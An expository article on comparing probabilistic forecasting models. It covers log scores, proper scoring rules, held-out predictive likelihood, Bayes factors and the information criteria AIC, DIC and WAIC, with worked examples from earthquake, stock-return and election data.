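# Comparing probabilistic forecasting models on small test sets: predictive likelihood and information criteria

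## Probabilistic forecasts and how they are scored

A probabilistic forecast gives a probability to every possible outcome of a future event, whereas a point forecast names a single outcome. Statisticians can rank probabilistic models by how much probability each gave to outcomes that were not used to fit it. They can also use an information criterion, which measures how closely a model fits all the data and applies a penalty for the model's flexibility.

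These rankings can contradict each other. Kolev and Ross (2020), in *Semiparametric Bayesian Forecasting of Spatial Earthquake Occurrences*, fitted two versions of an earthquake model to the records of four regions. In every region, the version with the better deviance information criterion (DIC) gave the held-out later earthquakes a lower probability than the other version did. Two of the regions had only 20 and 46 held-out earthquakes.

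### The log score

Probabilities matter because many decisions depend on unlikely outcomes as well as the most likely one. Besher, Pathak and colleagues (2026) give two examples in *Beyond Point Forecasts*. Health authorities planning hospital capacity need to know how uncertain the forecast case count is, and financial risk managers care more about the tails of a distribution than its average.

For a yes-or-no event, the forecast is one number, the probability of yes. For a continuous quantity such as temperature, no exact value has any appreciable probability, so the forecast is a density, which is a curve. Its height at a point, multiplied by the width of a narrow interval around that point, gives the probability that the value falls in the interval.

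The log score of a forecast is the natural logarithm of the probability, or the density, that the forecast gave to what happened. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) uses the example of a football match that Brazil won. A forecaster who gave Brazil a 55 per cent chance scores −0.60, one who gave each of the three possible results a probability of one third scores −1.10, and one who gave a different result a probability of 1 scores minus infinity, which no later scores can offset.

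Log scores on successive outcomes add up, because the probabilities multiply and a logarithm turns products into sums. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a difference of one nat means that one forecast gave the outcome e (about 2.72) times the probability that the other did. In the football match, the scores of −0.60 and −1.10 differ by half a nat, which corresponds to a factor of 1.65, or 55 per cent divided by a third. Densities can exceed one, so log scores on continuous quantities can be positive, and switching from metres to centimetres lowers each of them by 4.6 nats. Only differences between forecasts of the same outcomes are meaningful.

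Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define the score so that higher is better and trace it to a 1952 paper by I. J. Good. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, point out that most of the more recent literature negates the score, so that lower is better. In all the figures below, higher is better.

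Scoring forecasters by the probability they gave to the outcome is simpler than using its logarithm, but it rewards misreporting. A forecaster who believes that rain has a 70 per cent chance expects a score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 from reporting 70 per cent, and 0.70 from reporting that rain is certain. A scoring rule is proper if no report gives forecasters a higher expected score, under their own beliefs, than reporting those beliefs. It is strictly proper if every other report gives a lower expected score.

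The log score is strictly proper, which is easy to show for a yes-or-no event. If a forecaster believes that the probability of yes is q and states p, the expected log score is q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p). Its slope in p is (q − p) / (p(1 − p)), which is positive below q and negative above it, so the only maximum is at p = q. For example, a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70 per cent expects a score of −0.61 from stating 70 per cent and −0.76 from stating 90 per cent.

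The result also holds for densities. If outcomes come from a density g and the forecast is f, the expected shortfall in log score from forecasting f instead of g is the average of log(g/f) under g (Lindgren 2026, *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*). This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, which is zero when f and g are the same and positive otherwise. Without the logarithm, the true density may not have the highest expected score. Gneiting and Raftery show that if a forecaster believes the outcome is standard normal, a uniform forecast over a narrow interval around zero can have a higher expected density at the outcome than the normal forecast.

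A proper scoring rule can still be exploited. When outcomes can take only certain values, as rounded measurements do, a density forecast can get a very high log score by placing tall spikes on exactly those values. Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem came up in a 2005 contest, the Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty Challenge. Scoring the probabilities of the permitted values instead of a density avoids it.

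### Fitting data, test data and overfitting

Most forecasts come from a model with unknown parameters, which the modeller learns about from the fitting data. The earthquake study uses Bayesian statistics, in which the modeller starts with a prior, a distribution that describes which parameter values are plausible before seeing the data. Combining the prior with the data gives the posterior, which describes which values are plausible given the data.

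The forecast averages the model's predictions over the posterior. For example, a model might treat outcomes as normal with standard deviation 1 around an unknown mean, with a nearly flat prior on that mean. If four fitting observations average 0.3, the posterior for the mean centres on 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The forecast for the next outcome is then normal around 0.3 with a standard deviation of 1.12, a little wider than the noise alone because the mean is uncertain.

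Most models have no such formula. Software draws many parameter values from the posterior, computes the outcome's density under each, averages these densities and then takes the logarithm. The order matters. If two equally plausible parameter values assign densities of 0.4 and 0.1 to an outcome, the forecast density is 0.25 and the log score is −1.39, whereas averaging the two logarithms would give −1.61.

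The prior affects this calculation only through the posterior. Gelman, Hwang and Vehtari (2013) explain in *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* that the prior matters for estimating the parameters but is not a separate part of assessing how well the model predicts. With sparse data, it can still have a large influence, and they warn that a poor prior can then lead to poor predictions.

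To judge the forecasts, the modeller holds out some outcomes as a test set. The predictive likelihood is the probability or density that the averaged forecast assigns to the test set. The fitting data are unsuitable for this purpose because the parameters have already been adjusted to the noise in those data.

Lindgren shows the effect in a small simulation. The fitting data were 20 observations from a known process, a straight-line trend with noise that grows along the line. A model of the right form, with four parameters estimated from those observations, scored 0.03 nats per observation better on them than the true process did. The score is proper, so no forecast can beat the true process on average over new data, and the model's lead must come from adapting to the 20 values that happened to come up. On 2,000 fresh observations, the fitted model scored 0.21 nats per observation worse than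 the true process. Part of that loss arose because the fresh observations covered a range twice as wide as the fitting data, so the model had to extrapolate for about half of them. Lindgren reports a score that, for normal forecasts, is twice the negative log score up to a constant, so the figures here are half the published differences.

Overfitting is this kind of adaptation taken far enough that the fit improves while the forecasts get worse. A more flexible model can still forecast better than a simpler one. In the same simulation, a cruder model with one constant mean and one constant variance scored worse than the four-parameter model by 0.14 nats per observation on the fitting data and by 2.4 on the fresh data. A few outlying observations accounted for most of the cruder model's poor score. Scores on the fitting data therefore ranked the two estimated models correctly but greatly understated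 the gap between them, and they wrongly ranked the true process below the four-parameter model.

### The expected log predictive density

A fitted model's expected log predictive density is its average log score over all the new observations that the data-generating process might produce. *When can we trust Bayesian cross-validation computation?* (2026) uses it as the measure of predictive performance and treats cross-validation, which scores each part of the data with a model fitted to the rest, as a way of estimating it. Gustafsson and Villani (2026), in *Log predictive density score estimation in the presence of outliers*, call the log predictive score and related estimators of this quantity the "de facto standard" for comparing Bayesian models.

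Outside a simulation, we can't compute the expected log score on new data, because it is an average over the true process, which is unknown. Gelman and colleagues review the available estimates. The log score on the fitting data is quick to compute but in general too high. Information criteria such as DIC start from something like that score and subtract a correction for the number of parameters, or for an effective number where a plain count would mislead. Cross-validation and test sets score the model on data not used to fit it. The review concludes, "We know of no approximation that works in general", and adds that the corrected scores are right at best on average, so they can be wrong on any particular data set.

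DIC and the predictive likelihood therefore estimate roughly the same unknown quantity. If both estimates were exact and the future resembled the past, they would rank any two models the same way. When their rankings differ, as they did for the earthquakes, the cause must be chance, bias in one of the estimates, or a change in the process between the fitting and test periods.

### Two normal forecasts

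A pair of simple forecasts shows how much chance can do by itself. Forecast A is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Forecast B is normal with the same mean and standard deviation 2. On an outcome y, the log score of A is −0.919 − y²/2 and that of B is −1.612 − y²/8, so the score difference, A minus B, is

0.693 − 0.375 y².

The constant 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. It appears because B's density curve is twice as wide as A's and so half as high at the centre. A scores higher when y is within 1.36 of zero. A can lead by at most 0.693 nats on a single outcome, but it can trail by any amount. At y = 4, for example, it trails by 5.31 nats.

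Here are the scores for five invented outcomes.

| Outcome y | Log score of A | Log score of B | Score difference, A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.04 | −1.64 | 0.60 |
| −1.0 | −1.42 | −1.74 | 0.32 |
| 0.2 | −0.94 | −1.62 | 0.68 |
| −0.8 | −1.24 | −1.69 | 0.45 |
| 2.4 | −3.80 | −2.33 | −1.47 |
| Total | −8.44 | −9.02 | 0.58 |

A scores higher on four of the five outcomes and finishes 0.58 nats ahead, so its joint density for all five is 1.8 times B's. A led by 2.05 nats after four outcomes, but the outcome at 2.4 removed most of that lead. If that outcome had been 2.8, B would have finished 0.20 nats ahead.

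Both forecasts are scored on the same outcomes, so the difference between their total scores is the sum of the row-by-row differences. *When to Repeat a Biomarker Test?* (2026) uses this to compare models of medical measurements on individuals outside the fitting data. Lindgren recommends working with these paired differences because outcomes that are hard for one model to predict are often hard for the other, and because the differences make it easy to estimate the comparison's uncertainty.

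Now suppose that A is right, so the outcomes come from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. Then y² averages 1, and A gains 0.693 − 0.375 = 0.318 nats per outcome on average, which is the gap between the expected log predictive densities of −1.419 for A and −1.737 for B. If B is right, y² averages 4 and B gains 0.807 nats per outcome on average. This margin is larger because the log score heavily penalizes a forecast that is too narrow for outcomes in the tails. The comparison still makes sense when neither forecast is right. If the true distribution is normal around zero with some other standard deviation, A is the better forecast as long as that standard deviation is below 1.36.

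Counting the outcomes on which each forecast scores higher is a poor way to compare two forecasts. When B is right, A still scores higher on about half of all outcomes, and B scores higher overall only because its margins are larger.

With ten outcomes, the total difference is 6.93 minus 0.375 times the sum of the squared outcomes, so B leads whenever that sum exceeds 18.48. If A is right, the sum follows a chi-squared distribution with ten degrees of freedom, and B leads about 5% of the time. If B is right, A leads between 8% and 9% of the time. With only five outcomes, as in the table, the wrong forecast leads about 10% of the time when A is right and about 20% when B is right. Neither forecast has any parameters to estimate, so these errors are not due to overfitting.

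## The case for ranking by predictive likelihood on unseen data

People who rank models by their scores on held-out outcomes know that a short test can put the wrong model ahead, as it sometimes does with forecasts A and B. They accept this risk because the method makes so few assumptions. Since a forecasting model's purpose is to forecast, they think its forecasts of outcomes it wasn't fitted to are the only evidence a comparison needs.

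### Judging forecasters by their forecasts

In 1984, the statistician Philip Dawid gave this view a general form as the prequential (short for "predictive sequential") principle. A forecaster states a probability distribution for the next outcome, sees the outcome, and repeats this for each later outcome. Under the principle, an assessment of the forecaster should depend only on the stated distributions and the outcomes that followed, not on the reasoning behind the forecasts or what the forecaster would have stated if earlier outcomes had been different.

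Geweke and Amisano (2009), in *Optimal Prediction Pools*, take the same approach to economic models. They require a prediction model to use only information available before the outcome and to supply a complete probability density. Any model that does both can enter the comparison, including one based entirely on a person's judgement.

The log score fits the principle well because it is local, meaning that it depends only on the density the forecast gave to the outcome that occurred. When there are at least three possible outcomes, it is the only proper local score, apart from changes of scale and added terms that are the same for every forecast. Vehtari and Ojanen (2012) also argue, in *A survey of Bayesian predictive methods for model assessment, selection and comparison*, that predictive performance can be checked because it is defined in terms of future observations, which eventually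 arrive, whereas a model's parameters usually can't be observed.

With held-out scoring, the modeller also doesn't have to choose a penalty for complexity, because having to estimate parameters already lowers the forecasts' scores. Consider again the normal model with an unknown mean and a flat prior on it. A modeller forecasts each outcome from the ones before it, starting with the second. After n outcomes, the total log score is lower than that of a normal forecast centred, with hindsight, on the average of all n and scored on the same outcomes. The shortfall is ½ log n plus half the squared distance between the first outcome and that average. If the model is correct, the shortfall averages 2.8 nats after 100 outcomes. It differs for other models, but the modeller doesn't need to calculate it.

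Predictive likelihood on unseen data penalizes complexity only when it makes the forecasts worse. *Scalable inference for a full multivariate stochastic volatility model* (2015) illustrates this with models in which a few common factors drive the volatility of many series. Among models with independent factors, the one with two factors scored 50.9 nats higher than the one with three, and further factors lowered the score because they mostly added noise. But a 29-factor model from outside that class scored 71.1 nats higher than the best independent-factor model.

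For some models, the number of parameters isn't well defined. A stochastic volatility model treats the volatility of each day's return as a hidden quantity that follows its own random path. In a five-year window, it has a handful of parameters, or more than 1,250 if the hidden volatilities count. The volatility models of Mark Jensen and John Maheu also describe the daily shocks with a Dirichlet process mixture, in which the number of components in use depends on the data. The predictive likelihood requires only a density for the next outcome, which all these models provide.

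### Computing the predictive likelihood

The log score of a test outcome is the logarithm of its average density over draws from the posterior. Averaging the logarithms instead gives a lower number, or an equal one if every draw gives the same density. This is because the logarithm curves downwards, so it never rises above its tangent lines. If m is the average density, the tangent at m gives log x ≤ log m + (x − m)/m for every density x. Averaged over the draws, the last term is zero, so the average of the logarithms is at most log m.

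The error is larger for more surprising outcomes. In the earlier example with four fitting observations, the forecast was centred on 0.3. For an outcome at a distance d from that centre, averaging the logarithms gives a result that is too low by 0.013 + 0.1d² nats. This is negligible at the centre, but 0.91 nats at an outcome of 3.3. The average of the logarithms isn't the log score of any forecast, because the curve it implies encloses an area of only 0.88, and a probability density must enclose an area of 1. It is, however, used in calculating DIC.

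With more than one test outcome, the modeller has to decide how much the model may learn during the test. The simplest design is a fixed split, which fits the model once and scores each test outcome separately. Kolev and Ross used a fixed split for the earthquakes. The modeller can also score the test set as a block, by multiplying the densities of all its outcomes under each draw, averaging the products across draws and taking the logarithm. A third design is to forecast one step at a time and refit the model after each outcome.

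Scoring a block gives the same total as forecasting one step at a time with refitting, because the probability of two events is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first. Separate scores from a single fit add up to something else. These are the totals for two test outcomes in the example with the unknown mean:

| Test outcomes | Separate scores from one fit | Block, or one step at a time with refitting |
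|---|---|---|
| 1.3, then 1.3 | −2.86 | −2.71 |
| 1.3, then −0.7 | −2.86 | −3.04 |

Each outcome is one unit from the forecast centre of 0.3, so the separate scores are the same in both rows. With refitting, the first outcome moves the centre up to 0.5, which helps if the second outcome is also high and hurts if it is low.

The best test design depends on how people will use the forecasts. A bank that re-estimates its model every evening should test one-day forecasts and refit the model before each one, and an agency that publishes a five-year hazard map should test forecasts five years ahead. *Sparse Bayesian time-varying covariance estimation in many dimensions* (2016) starts with a fit to the first 3,000 days of returns for 300 stocks, scores the forecasts for one and ten days ahead, and repeats the process with more data.

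Refitting takes a lot of computing time. *Hierarchical Markov Normal Mixture Models with Applications to Financial Asset Returns* (2024) reports that one careful fit to five years of daily data takes under ten minutes, so a fit for each of some 7,300 days could occupy one processor for up to 50 days. The block calculation needs only one fit, but with a long test set a few draws can dominate the average of the products, which makes the result unreliable. Sequential Monte Carlo is an alternative that carries a weighted set of parameter draws forward and adjusts it as each outcome arrives. *Online Bayesian Inference for a Dirichlet Process Mixture of Binary Logit Models* (Watanabe, Choudhury and Hess, 2026) develops a version for a model of travel choices whose number of clusters can grow. In the paper's simulations, the final results were close to those of a full refit.

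### The link to Bayes factors

One-step forecasts with refitting connect the method to an older part of Bayesian statistics. The marginal likelihood of a model is the probability or density that it gives to all the data, averaged over the prior. By the multiplication rule, the marginal likelihood of n outcomes is

p(y₁) × p(y₂ given y₁) × … × p(yₙ given y₁, …, yₙ₋₁),

which is the product of the one-step predictive densities. If scoring starts only after the first s outcomes, the product of the remaining terms is the marginal likelihood of all n outcomes divided by that of the first s.

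The ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods is the Bayes factor, the number by which the data multiply the odds between the models. The lead in total log score is therefore the logarithm of a Bayes factor. Geweke (1994), in *Bayesian Comparison of Econometric Models*, used this factorization to compute the odds between models. *Dealing with Stochastic Volatility in Time Series Using the R Package stochvol* (2019) compares models of exchange rates. Relative to a constant-volatility model, a stochastic volatility model scored 176.52 nats higher, and a GARCH model, in which today's volatility depends on yesterday's volatility and return, scored 166.37 nats higher. The difference of 10.15 nats corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 25,000 in favor of stochastic volatility over GARCH.

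The link also brings in a weakness of Bayes factors, which can depend heavily on the prior. Suppose two modellers both use the model with an unknown mean. One gives the mean a normal prior around zero with a standard deviation of 10, and the other uses a standard deviation of 1,000, both intending the prior to be vague. If the first outcome is near zero, its log score is −3.23 for the first modeller and −7.83 for the second. The gap of 4.6 nats corresponds to odds of 100 to 1 between models that differ only in the width of the prior. By the fifth outcome, the two modellers' log scores for that outcome differ by about a thousandth of a nat for any ordinary value. As the prior widens without limit, the marginal likelihood tends to zero however well the fitted model describes the data, a result statisticians call the Bartlett paradox.

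Nearly all the distortion from the prior is in the first few terms, so the remedy is to leave them out. *Hierarchical Markov Normal Mixture Models with Applications to Financial Asset Returns* does this, and starts scoring after 1,250 days of returns. With thousands of outcomes, the omission hardly matters. With a few dozen, each outcome used for the run-in noticeably shrinks the test set, and a flexible model needs a longer run-in than a simple one. Someone with a short record has to choose between scoring forecasts that reflect the prior and ranking models on very few scores.

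### Thirty years of stock returns

*Comparing and evaluating Bayesian predictive distributions of asset returns* (Geweke and Amisano, 2010) compares five models of the daily returns on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, from 1976 to 2005. Geweke and Amisano's 2009 paper makes a closely related comparison of six models over the same period. Each model made a forecast for each of the 7,324 trading days from 15 December 1976 to 16 December 2005, using only data from the preceding 1,250 trading days, or about five years.

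The simplest model treats returns as independent draws from one normal distribution. Three others are GARCH models. Two of these, one of them an exponential version (EGARCH), have normal shocks, and the third has Student t shocks, which make extreme returns more likely. The remaining two are a stochastic volatility model and a hierarchical Markov mixture, in which the market moves between hidden states that each have their own mixture of normal distributions. Forecasts from three of the models averaged over the posterior, while the others used only the parameter values that best fitted the window.

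| Model | Parameters | Nats behind the leader | Nats per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| GARCH with Student t shocks | Posterior average | 0 | 0 |
| Hierarchical Markov mixture | Posterior average | 19 | 0.003 |
| Stochastic volatility | Posterior average | 143 | 0.020 |
| EGARCH | Best fit | 232 | 0.032 |
| GARCH with normal shocks | Best fit | 257 | 0.035 |
| Independent normal | Best fit | 1,253 | 0.171 |

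Tiny daily advantages add up to large totals over 7,324 days. The 257-nat gap between the two simpler GARCH models reflects both fatter tails and any contribution from averaging over parameters. Geweke and Amisano say that even the 19-nat lead strongly suggests overwhelming odds for the Student t model. Taken as a Bayes factor, that lead would mean odds of more than 100 million to 1.

But the order of the top two models depends on the five-year window. *Hierarchical Markov Normal Mixture Models* also scores forecasts that use the entire record up to each day. With the longer record, the mixture models gained about 100 to 200 nats on the S&P 500 returns, the other models gained less than 100, and the GARCH model with Student t shocks did not improve. The best mixture then led every rival by more than 200 nats. A model that describes a stable process should forecast better with more data, so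 the result suggests that the parameters of the Student t model drift over the decades. The 19-nat lead applies to models fitted to five-year windows, and the odds of 100 million to 1 don't measure how easily a different fitting scheme could reverse it.

Results also varied by asset. For the dollar-pound exchange rate, the best mixture scored more than 300 nats higher than the Student t model with five-year windows and more than 500 higher with the full record, but for bond returns their scores were close.

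A ranking also can't show whether the best model is any good. The 2010 article therefore adds a check based on the probability integral transform, which is the probability a forecast assigned to values below the actual outcome. If the forecasts are right, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Geweke and Amisano conclude that the two methods are complementary, because each reveals strengths and weaknesses that the other doesn't. The mixture models failed a check of this kind in systematic ways, despite their high scores.

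### When one outcome decides the ranking

The most common complaint about the log score is that one surprising outcome can decide a comparison. In the running example, A scores 3.90 nats lower than B on an outcome of 3.5. If A is right, it gains an average of 0.318 nats on B per outcome, so making up the loss takes about twelve ordinary outcomes.

Financial data contain much larger surprises. On an outcome ten standard deviations from the centre, a normal forecast scores −50.9, while a Student t forecast with five degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation scores −11.3. This gap of almost 40 nats on a single day is twice the margin that separated the two leading models after 29 years. Large gaps can also arise when a forecast is too wide for a calm period. *Bayesian modeling and forecasting of 24-hour high-frequency volatility* (2012) reports a spike in the log Bayes factors on 24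 October 2008, during the financial crisis, when models with fast-moving volatility did relatively well because they could narrow their forecasts quickly.

Defenders of the score reply that A deserves the loss. A put the chance of an outcome at least as far out as 3.5 at about 1 in 2,150, while B put it at 1 in 12.5. A risk manager who relied on A would have been badly unprepared. The loss also doesn't depend on exactly where the outcome fell. If we record any outcome beyond 3 in either direction only as "beyond 3" and score each forecast on the probability it gave that event, A still trails by 3.90 nats, because B gave the event 49 times the probability.

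The log score also has a theoretical advantage when one of the two forecasts, A or B, is exactly right. The difference in total log score is then the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, for any given rate of wrongly choosing B when A is right, the rule that chooses B when its lead in total log score exceeds a threshold chooses B most often when B is right.

The argument is weaker when both forecasts are wrong, as they usually are. Suppose 99 per cent of outcomes come from a standard normal distribution and 1 per cent come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10. B is then the better forecast by 0.05 nats per outcome on average, entirely because of the rare large values. A test set of 20 outcomes has an 82 per cent chance of containing none of them, and in that case A almost always leads. Most small test sets therefore favour A, and the few that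 contain a rare value favour B by a margin that is a poor guide to how often such values occur. Reporting the largest contributions to the total at least makes the problem visible. *Sparse Bayesian time-varying covariance estimation in many dimensions* lists the three largest daily gains next to the average gain for this kind of comparison. A standard error for the score difference also helps, although it is unreliable when the test set contains none of the rare values.

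### Other scores

Someone who wants extreme outcomes to count for less can use another proper score, usually the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) if the outcomes are real-valued. Waghmare and Ziegel describe it as the most popular choice in meteorology. The CRPS equals the average distance between the outcome and a random draw from the forecast, minus half the average distance between two such draws. Lower is better, and the score has the same unit as the outcome.

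At an outcome of 3.5, the CRPS is 2.94 for A and 2.44 for B, a difference of 0.50 in B's favor. If A is right, its average advantage is 0.092 per outcome, so this one outcome cancels the lead A would be expected to gain over between five and six outcomes, about half as many as under the log score. A can never trail by more than 0.564, however far out the outcome falls, because both forecasts incur a loss close to the full distance when the outcome is distant. The drawback is that the CRPS barely distinguishes a large surprise from an absurd one. A trails by 0.53 at an outcome of 4 and by 0.56 at an outcome of 40, which is practically impossible under A.

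Weighted scores emphasise the outcomes that matter for a decision, such as large losses or severe floods. Adding up the log scores of the extreme outcomes and ignoring the rest is not proper, because forecasters could improve their expected score by putting too much probability in the tails. A proper version scores each extreme outcome by its forecast density and every other outcome by the total probability that the forecast gave to the ordinary range. If that range runs from −2 to 2, each ordinary outcome gives A a lead of 0.34 nats, because A gave the range 95 per cent and B gave it 68 per cent.

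A proper score ranks the true distribution first in the long run, but Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently even with unlimited data. They consider this unavoidable and advise choosing the score to suit the application.

Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?*, give a simple example in which the model with the higher log score makes worse point forecasts. They generated 100,000 points around a straight line, with noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails than a normal distribution. The first model had the correct line but assumed normal noise. The second assumed Laplace noise, but its intercept was fixed at 0.45 instead of the true value of zero. On 395,000 test points, the second model had the higher log score, at −1.389 per point against −1.420,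 but the first had the lower root mean squared error (the typical distance between the outcome and the centre of the forecast), at 1.000 against 1.025. With that much data, the disagreement is not due to chance.

Both results are correct because the root mean squared error depends only on the centre of the forecast, while the log score depends on its whole shape. In the log score, a better description of the noise more than made up for a slightly misplaced line. Someone who will act on the point forecast alone should prefer the first model. Deshpande and colleagues recommend that analysts state their goal and choose a measure to match it, but still consider the log score a compelling option for prediction.

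Most Bayesian models need approximate computation. A higher test score does not necessarily mean that an approximation is closer to the exact posterior, though researchers often treat it as a sign of this. In one of the paper's experiments, the noise in 100 data points grew with the explanatory variable, while the model assumed constant noise. An approximation that greatly exaggerated the uncertainty about the parameters scored better on 10,000 test points than the exact posterior, because its wider forecasts covered more of the data. The exact posterior put the slope between 0.63 and 1.07 with 95 per cent probability. The best-scoring approximation gave a range from −0.29 to 1.99, which would leave an analyst unsure whether there was any relationship.

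This can also happen when the model is correctly specified. With only ten data points, several approximations that were too wide again beat the exact posterior. The log score measures how close the forecasts are to the process that generated the data, and with so little data even the exact posterior can produce forecasts some way from it. This is not a problem for ranking forecasts, since a forecast that does better on new outcomes is the better forecast however it was produced. But the score depends on both the model and its approximation, so an error in the computation can move a model up the ranking.

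## The case for information criteria that use all the data

A modeller who holds back ten of 40 observations for testing fits the model to only 30, which makes it poorer than necessary, and then ranks it on only ten scores. With an information criterion, the modeller fits the model to all 40, scores it on the same 40, and subtracts an estimate of how much too high that score is.

### Optimism and AIC

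The optimism of a fitted model is the average amount by which its total log score on the fitting data exceeds its total on the same number of new observations. If the data determine each of the model's k parameters well, the optimism is about k nats, however many observations there are.

On average, a model with k fitted parameters has a total log score about k nats higher on its fitting data than on new data of the same size. This gap comes from two differences between the fitted parameter values and the best possible ones, which have the highest expected log score on new data. The fitted values maximize the log-likelihood, which is the total log score of the fitting data as a function of the parameters. The log-likelihood is roughly a parabola near its peak, and the best possible values score below the peak by about half a chi-squared variable with k degrees of freedom, which averages k/2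 nats. The expected log score on new data peaks at the best possible values and has about the same curvature. The fitted values are just as far from this peak, so they score about k/2 nats below it on average. The best possible values have the same expected score on both data sets, so the two differences add up to about k nats.

The result is exact for a normal model with an unknown mean and a standard deviation of 1. The squared distances of the n fitting observations from their sample mean add up to n − 1 on average, and those of n new observations from the same mean add up to n + 1. Each log score includes minus half a squared distance, so the total log scores differ by one nat on average.

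The Akaike information criterion (AIC), which Hirotugu Akaike published in 1973, subtracts k from the log-likelihood at its peak. By convention it then multiplies the result by −2, which puts it on the scale of the deviance:

AIC = −2 × (log-likelihood at the best-fitting values) + 2k.

A lower AIC is better, and a difference of 2 in AIC corresponds to a difference of one nat in estimated log likelihood on new data. Gelman and colleagues apply AIC to a regression of the incumbent party's vote share on income growth in 15 American presidential elections. The model has three parameters, an intercept, a slope and a noise level. Its maximum log likelihood is −40.3 nats, and subtracting one nat per parameter gives an estimate of −43.3 for 15 new elections.

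### DIC and WAIC

Counting parameters overstates a model's flexibility when the prior constrains those parameters. DIC, which David Spiegelhalter and three co-authors introduced in 2002, instead estimates an effective number of parameters from the posterior. Their paper had 15,320 citations on Google Scholar by March 2025, partly because the BUGS software computes DIC automatically.

The calculation uses the same parabola. With plenty of data and a weak prior, the log-likelihood across posterior draws is its peak value minus half a chi-squared variable with k degrees of freedom. The deviance is minus twice the log-likelihood, so on average across the draws it lies k above its minimum. This gives the usual penalty, the effective number of parameters:

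p_D = (average deviance over the posterior) − (deviance at the posterior mean of the parameters).

DIC is then the deviance at the posterior mean plus 2p_D.

An alternative penalty is twice the posterior variance of the log-likelihood. If the log-likelihood varies over the posterior like half a chi-squared variable with k degrees of freedom, its variance is k/2, so this penalty is again k. Gelman and colleagues note that p_D is more stable numerically but can be negative if the posterior mean is far from the posterior's peak. The variance version is always positive. p_D also depends on how the modeller writes the model. For example, the posterior mean of a standard deviation and the posterior mean of its square correspond to different parameter values.

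Sumio Watanabe introduced WAIC in 2010. To measure fit, the modeller scores the posterior-averaged forecast on each observation, as if that observation were a test outcome, and sums the scores. The penalty is the posterior variance of each observation's log density, summed over the observations. Another version of the penalty uses differences, but Gelman and colleagues recommend the variance version, which in practice gives results closer to leave-one-out cross-validation.

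WAIC estimates the score of the forecast a Bayesian would issue. AIC and DIC estimate the score of a plug-in forecast, which uses a single set of parameter values and ignores the uncertainty about them.

### The three criteria on four observations

This example uses four fitting observations (−0.9, 0.1, 0.5 and 1.5), a known standard deviation of 1 and a flat prior on the mean. The observations average 0.3, so the posterior for the mean is normal, centered at 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.5, as in the earlier example. The squared distances from 0.3 add up to 2.96, so the log-likelihood at 0.3 is 4 × (−0.919) − 1.48 = −5.156.

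At any other value θ of the mean, the log-likelihood is lower by 2(θ − 0.3)². The posterior average of (θ − 0.3)² is 0.25, so the log-likelihood averages −5.656. The average deviance is therefore 11.31, the deviance at the posterior mean is 10.31, and p_D is exactly 1. The variance version, which is twice the posterior variance of the log-likelihood, also gives 1, because 2(θ − 0.3)² is half a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom and so has variance one half.

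For WAIC, the posterior-averaged forecast is normal with mean 0.3 and variance 1.25, and its log scores on the four observations sum to −5.306. The posterior variance of an observation's log density is 1/32 plus a quarter of its squared distance from 0.3. This variance is 0.391 for each of the outer two observations and 0.041 for each of the inner two, for a total of 0.865.

| Criterion | Score on the four observations | Penalty | Estimated score on four new ones | Criterion |
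|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | −5.156 | 1 | −6.156 | 12.31 |
| DIC | −5.156 | 1 | −6.156 | 12.31 |
| WAIC | −5.306 | 0.865 | −6.171 | 12.34 |

WAIC's penalty should be smaller because a posterior-averaged forecast is a little wider than a plug-in forecast and gains less from being scored on the data used to fit it. Gelman and colleagues show that the posterior-averaged forecast's optimism in this model is n/(n + 1), or 0.8 with four observations, and WAIC's variance penalty averages 0.875.

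If the model is right, the Bayesian forecast scores −6.12 on average on four new observations. Averaged over many sets of four fitting observations, AIC and DIC give −6.18 and WAIC gives −6.20, so the bias is below a tenth of a nat even with so few observations. The AIC estimate varies far more than this by chance, with a standard deviation of 1.2 nats across these sets. Much of this variation is shared by all models fitted to the same data, so it cancels when we compare them.

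In the election example, p_D is 3.0 and the variance version of the WAIC penalty is 2.7, both close to the model's parameter count of three. The estimated scores for 15 new elections are −43.5 using p_D and −43.6 using the WAIC penalty.

An informative prior shrinks the penalty. If the prior on the mean carries as much information as m observations, p_D is n/(m + n), so a prior equivalent to four observations halves the penalty in the example. DIC also works with very vague priors. The previous section's two modellers had vague priors that made their log predictive likelihoods for one outcome differ by 4.6 nats, but their DIC estimates from these four observations differ by only 0.0025 nats. A modeller with a short record can therefore use DIC without setting aside part of it as a run-in.

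### The assumptions behind the penalty

The penalties are approximations that depend on several conditions. One is that the posterior is close to normal, so that a parabola describes the log-likelihood well wherever the posterior is concentrated. Models whose parameters the data can't determine, such as many mixture models, violate this condition. WAIC's justification extends to these models, unlike those of AIC and DIC.

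There also have to be far more observations than effective parameters. For a linear regression with normal noise, the exact optimism of the best-fitting plug-in forecast is kn/(n − k − 1), where k includes the noise variance. The small-sample version of AIC uses this as its penalty, and *Model Selection Techniques* (Ding, Tarokh and Yang, 2018) recommends this version when the sample is small compared with the number of parameters. For the 15 elections, this version raises the penalty from 3 to 4.1. With ten parameters and 20 observations, the optimism is 22 nats, more than twice the AIC penalty.

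Plummer (2009), in *Penalized Loss functions for Bayesian Model Choice*, derives a similar condition for DIC. In a linear model with known variance, an observation that contributes p to the effective number of parameters, p_D, should add p/(1 − p) to the penalty, but DIC adds only p. The two are nearly equal when p is 0.01, but at p = 0.5 the correct figure is twice as large. DIC therefore needs p_D to be much smaller than the number of observations, n, and no single observation to have much influence. Plummer warns that models with a separate random effect for each individual may not meet this condition.

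The observations also have to be independent given the parameters, or at least only weakly dependent. WAIC requires dividing the data into separate pieces, which Gelman and colleagues say is hard for time series, spatial data and networks. Earthquake catalogues are both time series and spatial data.

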